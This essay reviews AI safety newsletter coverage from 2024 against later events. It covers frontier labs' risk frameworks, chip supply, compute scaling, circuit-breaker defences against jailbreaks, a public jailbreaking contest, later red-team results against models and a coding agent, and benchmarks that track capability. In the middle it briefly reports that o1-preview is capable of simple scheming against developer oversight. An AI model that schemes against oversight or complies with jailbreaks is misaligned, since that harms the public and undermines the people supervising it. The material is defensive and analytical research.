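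By then a high rating had different consequences. OpenAI had rewritten the framework in April 2025, dropping persuasion from the tracked categories and replacing autonomy with AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that a system with high capability now needed safeguards before release, and one with critical capability needed them during development. The old rule had allowed the release of a dangerous model if safeguards lowered its rating to medium. Under the new rule, the rating doesn't have to fall, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* also defined "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. SB 1047's threshold for damage was much lower, starting at $500 million.

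CAIS reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems for deception, found o1-preview capable of simple scheming against its developers' oversight, but didn't mention evidence that the model was safer than GPT-4o in other respects. In OpenAI's tests on difficult harmful requests, including jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce output it was trained to refuse), o1-preview answered safely 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. It was also slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI credited the model's chain of thought, which let it reason about the safety rules before answering. The same ability therefore made o1-preview safer against ordinary misuse and added to Apollo's reasons for concern about scheming.

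### Chips and data centres

Training and running such models takes many chips, and CAIS covered the chip supply in three issues. The first, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #38* in July, reported that 10,900 semiconductor-related companies in China had closed in 2023, nearly double the number in 2022, and that 23 had withdrawn plans to go public since early 2023. One bankrupt company, Shanghai Wusheng Semiconductor, had been worth $2.5 billion. Meanwhile, the Chinese state raised $47.5 billion in May 2024 for the third phase of its chip investment fund.

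CAIS thought low investor confidence would probably hurt China's competitiveness in AI, but declined to predict whether subsidies would outweigh it. The number of closures is a poor guide because it doesn't account for how large the companies were or how many new ones opened. China's competitiveness also depended on more than chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to o1 on several of the same tests. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips, so R1 showed the strength of Chinese AI research but provided little evidence about China's own chip makers.

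The same issue covered draft US Treasury rules that would ban some American investments in Chinese AI and require investors to report others. CAIS expected final rules by the end of the year, and the Treasury issued them in October.

In August the newsletter covered a delay at Nvidia, whose chips most American AI developers use. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others had ordered tens of billions of dollars' worth of its new Blackwell chips, but Nvidia told customers that mass production of the first of them, the GB200, would start at least three months late. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, had found a design flaw that reduced the share of usable ones. CAIS expected little lasting damage to Nvidia but possible disruption for AI companies, and noted that OpenAI had reportedly been counting on Blackwell clusters by January. CAIS was right about Nvidia, which reported $11 billion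 of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025. The delay set AI developers back some months at most, and they could keep training on the older Hopper chips, as some analysts quoted in the issue had argued.

In Issue 41, CAIS reported that Elon Musk's xAI had switched on Colossus, a cluster in Memphis with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and would add 50,000 newer chips within months. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, and large runs often achieve around 40% of that. At this rate, by a rough calculation, Meta's 16,000 chips would need about six months to reach 10²⁶ operations, SB 1047's threshold, and Colossus's 100,000 would need about a month.

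CAIS added that a Tesla cluster in Texas might grow from 130 to 500 megawatts, enough to power about 500,000 homes, and that two companies had reportedly approached North Dakota about clusters costing $125 billion. CAIS might have warned readers that those clusters were a long way from being built. But its general claim, that AI was "on the cusp of a dramatic expansion in compute scale", was correct and if anything cautious. xAI doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips within months. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years, four times the figure reported from North Dakota.

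### Could test-time compute replace pretraining?

In 2024 many people in the industry suspected that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains. CAIS suggested in issue 42 that, if OpenAI's new scaling laws held, developers could "overcome pretraining scaling constraints" by using more test-time compute. The suggestion mattered because CAIS had just reported, in issue 40, that models' general ability closely followed their training compute.

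For the next year or so, events supported it. The best evidence comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in a test text, then average the results. If the model gave a token a probability of 50%, the loss for that token is 0.69, and at 80% it is 0.22, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers measure this before reinforcement learning begins, so it shows the gains from pretraining separately from later ones.

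Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, a successor to o1, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from OpenAI's data that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, since pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

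Progress across the industry also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. o1-preview came out five months after that date, so reasoning models are unlikely to explain the whole change, though such breakpoints are imprecise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures. Progress continued at its old pace on the fourth, which used coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools.

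None of this evidence separates the effect of test-time compute from that of reinforcement learning, however. Epoch AI notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and more computing power per answer at about the same time. A model that has not learned to reason well gains much less from extra time, so the benefits of reinforcement learning and test-time compute depend on each other. CAIS mentioned only test-time compute in its suggestion, but "reinforcement learning and test-time compute" would have been more accurate.

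The "constraints" on pretraining also turned out to be less permanent than the word suggests. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The geometric mean of the probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

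That number calls for caution because the test set was small. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. In gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong user suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the curve is steep partly because OpenAI was catching up, and it should be less steep over the next few years. The earlier slow period would also have reflected difficulties at OpenAI rather than a general limit on pretraining. Raschka likewise argues that pretraining never plateaued and merely attracted less attention than reasoning.

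Developers still disagree about how far they could go without better pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They raise this as a weakness in Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. In Anthropic's reply to that proposal, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Raschka thinks pretraining supplies the knowledge that later training teaches a model to use, which suggests that later training can replace better pretraining only up to a point. So far developers have not had to choose between the two, and the strongest models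 of 2026 combine better pretraining with much more reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's money and its nonprofit

o1 appeared while OpenAI was raising money to pay for all this. CAIS reported that the company expected more than $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, up from $86 billion. Talks with investors reportedly included removing a cap that limited their returns to 100 times what they had put in. OpenAI was also said to be planning to end the control of its nonprofit board and to give its chief executive, Sam Altman, a share of the company.

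The funding round closed on 2 October 2024, the day after the issue came out, and raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The restructuring took another year and ended differently from the plan. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. That October it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The cap on returns disappeared, as CAIS had reported it would, but Altman received no shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It appointed almost all of its own board members, so largely the same people sit on the company's board and on the board that oversees it.

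## Circuit breakers, a jailbreaking contest and safety benchmarks

Most developers try to prevent misuse by training their models to refuse harmful requests. The model can still write harmful text, however, if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Some developers add adversarial training, in which they attack the model and train it to resist, but new kinds of attack often still work. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a method for interrupting the model while it is producing harmful text, however the user got it to start.

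### How circuit breakers work

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's internal representation. This list defines an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and texts with similar meanings tend to have arrows that point in similar directions. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a harmful answer depends on much the same representations no matter how the user obtained it, so changing those representations should block many attacks at once.

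Their main technique, representation rerouting, uses two sets of training texts. The "circuit breaker set" contains harmful text written by an uncensored language model. The "retain set" contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, the researchers added examples of proper refusals so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests.

The researchers kept one copy of the model frozen and trained another. For each text they compared r, the representation in the frozen copy, with r′, the representation in the copy they were training. Training reduced this quantity:

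loss = a × max(0, cos(r, r′)) for harmful text + b × ‖r − r′‖ for harmless text

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The harmful-text term therefore turns the representation away from its original direction until it reaches a right angle. The harmless-text term is the distance between the two representations, which training keeps small. During training, the weight a falls to half its starting value while b rises from about zero to that same value, so the emphasis moves from breaking harmful representations to preserving the others. The whole process took 20 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip.

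In an invented two-dimensional example, the frozen model represents a harmful sentence as (3, 4). The trained copy starts with the same representation, so the cosine is 1. If training moves it to (4, 3), the cosine falls only to (3×4 + 4×3) ÷ (5×5) = 0.96. At (4, −3) the cosine is (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0, and the harmful-text term disappears. Moving on to (−3, −4) would make the cosine −1, but negative cosines count as 0, so the term would get no lower. If the representation of a harmless sentence meanwhile drifted from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), the other term would be 0.5, and training would pull that representation back towards (1, 2).

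The later layers can make little use of a rerouted representation. Under attack, the model typically begins a harmful answer, then produces meaningless text before it gives any useful information.

### What the tests found

Zou and colleagues tested two small open-weight models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that CAIS helped build. The table gives the share of requests that each model complied with, averaged over nine kinds of attack and one test with no attack.

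| Model | Refusal training only | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1% | Not tested | 3.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

In issue 38, CAIS reported an 87% reduction in harmful output for Llama 3 8B. In the 12 July version of the paper, 87% is the figure for Mistral, and the figure for Llama 3 is 90%. CAIS probably mixed up the two models, though the issue came out three days before that version and may have relied on an earlier draft. The mistake slightly understated the result. More importantly, CAIS gave only the relative reduction and not how often the protected model still complied. In the hardest test for Llama 3, compliance fell from 80.4% to 9.6%.

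For AI agents, CAIS and the paper's text both report a reduction of 83–84%. In the underlying tests, which used 100 harmful requests, a Llama 3 agent's compliance fell from 58% to 8% (an 86% reduction) when users simply asked, and from 82% to 14% (an 83% reduction) in a harder setting.

The claim of a capability loss under 1% holds for the averages. Llama 3's average score on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 68.3, although its score on one of them fell by almost two points. CAIS didn't mention a more noticeable rise in Llama 3's refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real users, from 2.2% to 6.2% (11 refusals to 31). The new rate was still far below the 20.6% of Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time.

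Two other results in the paper make circuit breakers look less special. Protection was weaker for kinds of harm unlike the training examples, so the method depends on its developers foreseeing what to block. The paper also tested a simpler defence, in which a small classifier read the model's representations and stopped the answer when it detected harm. On five of the tests, this cut Llama 3's average compliance from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The test favoured the classifier because the attackers did not know it was there, but much of the benefit may come simply from monitoring the model's internal state.

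Within weeks, outside researchers Schwinn and Geisler (2024) argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the circuit breakers paper may have overstated its main result, the robustness of its method. CAIS had rightly warned in issue 38 that no single approach was likely to be a perfect or permanent solution.

### Gray Swan's contest

A public contest was a tougher test because strangers could win money by breaking the models. Gray Swan, which Hendrycks had helped to found, opened its championship on 7 September 2024. According to *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, participants faced 25 models without knowing which was which. Breaking a model meant getting it to comply with three harmful requests from a list. The first person to break each model won $1,000, or $2,000 if it was one of the last five to be broken, and the ten most successful participants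 won another $1,000 each. The contest was to end once a set number of people had broken every model.

When issue 41 appeared four days later, participants had broken every model except Gray Swan's own, which had withstood more than 10,000 attempts. The broken models included ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. CAIS's review of the year later reported that a model trained with circuit breakers was eventually broken after 20,000 attempts. Gray Swan's final count (2024) was 631 participants and 100,000 attempts, an average of 4,000 per model, but it did not rank the models. Comparing 20,000 with that average somewhat exaggerates the difference in robustness, since participants had good reason to concentrate on the unbroken models, which carried larger prizes.

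CAIS gave two caveats to its conclusion that the problem was more tractable than people had thought. Participants could send only one prompt at a time, and CAIS expected longer conversations to break some models that had resisted single prompts. Participants also had no access to the models' weights, which would have allowed much stronger attacks, such as fine-tuning. Both caveats were correct and important. The circuit breakers paper, too, covered only single-turn conversations.

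CAIS missed a third limit. The contest did not measure whether the models were useful, so a model that refused every request would have won. Gray Swan also organised the contest in which it competed, and knew better than anyone what kind of attack its models would face. The contest was still decent evidence that a developer could make jailbreaking much more laborious, but poor evidence that a developer could prevent it, since an attacker needs only one success and others can often copy it.

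### How defences have held up since

Later tests fit this reading. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that safeguards had improved but it had still found ways around them in every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Protection also varied between companies.

The variation was still there in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, tested four leading models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from each with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, which is a more useful measure than a count of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while the other two did less well. An attacker can choose the weakest model, so the public gains less from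 the best safeguards than the companies' own results might suggest. Agents can also be much easier to misuse than the best chatbots. In September 2026 FAR.AI got Qoder CLI, a coding agent, to comply with 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests.

CAIS's optimism about robustness has held up fairly well for the best closed models. It is harder to check whether circuit breaking deserves the credit CAIS gave it, because large developers combine several safeguards and rarely say how much each contributes.

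Open-weight models are still harder to safeguard. CAIS said in its review of 2024 that it had developed safeguards that attackers could not remove even by fine-tuning. In October 2026 AISI assessed a different method for open-weight protein models, in which developers leave dangerous data out of the training set. The method worked well and did little damage to other abilities, but AISI found that fine-tuning might undo its effect.

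### What safety benchmarks measure

Developers usually support their claims about safety with benchmarks. In issue 40, CAIS reported on *Safetywashing* (2024), a study by its own researchers of how closely scores on these benchmarks follow a model's general ability. The title is their term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

The researchers began with a table of models' scores on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and medical knowledge. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, the first principal component, served as each model's capability score. It captured 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have had only pretraining. CAIS gave the figure as about 75%. Finally, they calculated each safety benchmark's "capabilities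 correlation", which is its correlation with the capability score.

The following invented example has five models and only two capability benchmarks.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −2.0 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 30 | −0.5 | 35 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 0.5 | 45 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 20 | 0.0 | 50 | 70 |
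| E | 70 | 50 | 2.0 | 60 | 40 |

To get the capability score, one rescales both benchmarks to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two positively correlated benchmarks, the method gives them equal weight, so the score is their sum divided by √2. Here it captures 85% of the variance. The researchers used Spearman correlation, which compares only the models' ranks:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

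On truthfulness, only C and D change places relative to the capability ranking. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9, or 90%. For jailbreak resistance, they add up to 24, and the correlation is −20%. A developer could raise its truthfulness score just by building a more capable model, but that would not improve its jailbreak resistance.

About half of the real safety benchmarks followed capability closely. These are some of the results for chat models.

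| Area | Benchmark | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Fixed adversarial questions | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Model-written questions | −66.8% |
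| Weapons knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Higher scores are better on every benchmark, so the negative correlations mean that more capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. CAIS classed jailbreaks as "low correlation", which is reasonable because with only 26 models, correlations of around −30% could easily be due to chance.

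CAIS also reported a 96.5% correlation between the capability score and the logarithm of training compute. That figure applies to base models only. It is a rank correlation, so taking the logarithm doesn't change it. Models trained with more compute almost always ranked higher on capability, but the correlation doesn't measure how much each extra operation adds to the score. All the language models in the study were open-weight, and none came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the results may not carry over to the frontier models of the time.

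### Should safety benchmarks avoid tracking capability?

The researchers advised developers of new safety benchmarks to report the capabilities correlation and to design tests for which it is low. They argued partly that if a problem shrinks as models grow, companies will solve it anyway while making better products, so safety researchers should work on something else. A companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, recommends focusing on problems "that aren’t solved with scale".

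The other part concerns incentives. For example, Google DeepMind reported results on one half of a bias test as a safety measure for its Gemma models. The test's designers had included that half only as an ordinary comprehension exercise for comparison, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities.

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure, mixes calibration with accuracy and had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%, so it is the better choice for assessing calibration.

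One objection is that a property can correlate with capability and still matter for safety. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions needs it to be accurate, whether the accuracy comes from safety research or a larger training run. The researchers accept that such properties can be desirable, but reply that overall risk may not fall as these properties improve, because the same models also become more useful to criminals. That is a good reason to separate safety from capability when allocating research money, but not to drop tests that correlate with capability when deciding whether a model is ready for release.

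The advice to seek a low correlation is also too simple. Scores on WMDP, CAIS's own benchmark of weapons knowledge, correlate with capability more strongly than those on most of the tests the study criticises, but they fall as capability rises. The researchers consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because a developer cannot improve its score by scaling up. A better rule would be that scaling alone should not raise the score. That rule would still not be enough to identify a good benchmark, because a test that scored models at random would also satisfy it.

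Another objection is that comparing safety methods on a single model holds capability constant, whatever the benchmark. The researchers reply that people tend to stop using such controls once a benchmark becomes popular, as happened in image recognition. They also acknowledge that correlations with capability may change with new training methods. o1-preview was both more capable than GPT-4o and better at resisting harmful requests, so jailbreak resistance might have looked less independent of capability if the researchers had measured it a few months later.

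CAIS later overstated the study's findings. In its review of 2024, CAIS said the study showed that much existing "safety" work was not "measuring or improving a distinct dimension from general capabilities". But the study tested benchmarks, and research can reduce a danger that no benchmark yet measures.

### The criticism of alignment theory

CAIS also used the study to criticise the "complicated verbal arguments" common in alignment theory, the largely conceptual study of how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend. For most research areas, the researchers listed plausible arguments for and against working on each, then showed that the correlation with capability depended on the benchmark. For instance, a theorist might argue that a sufficiently intelligent model would not fall for crude tricks. More capable models did better on the fixed adversarial questions, but not against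 the jailbreaks. They also knew more about ethics, but did not behave more ethically in a test based on text adventure games.

This is fair evidence that researchers should measure a benchmark's correlation when that is easy, rather than guess it from an argument. But it does not support the paper's conclusion that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research on machine learning. Hendrycks wrote the lists of arguments himself and labeled them dubious in their headings, and nobody asked alignment theorists to predict the correlations. Much of their work also concerns systems that do not exist yet and so cannot be measured. The paper concedes that speculation can help to identify possible failures, and gives the example of corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. CAIS left this concession out of issue 40.

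The researchers' advice also depends on the kind of argument they distrust. Their data show which problems shrank among the open models of early 2024. Concluding that the same problems will keep shrinking in much more powerful systems, and that safety researchers can leave them alone, requires reasoning beyond the data.
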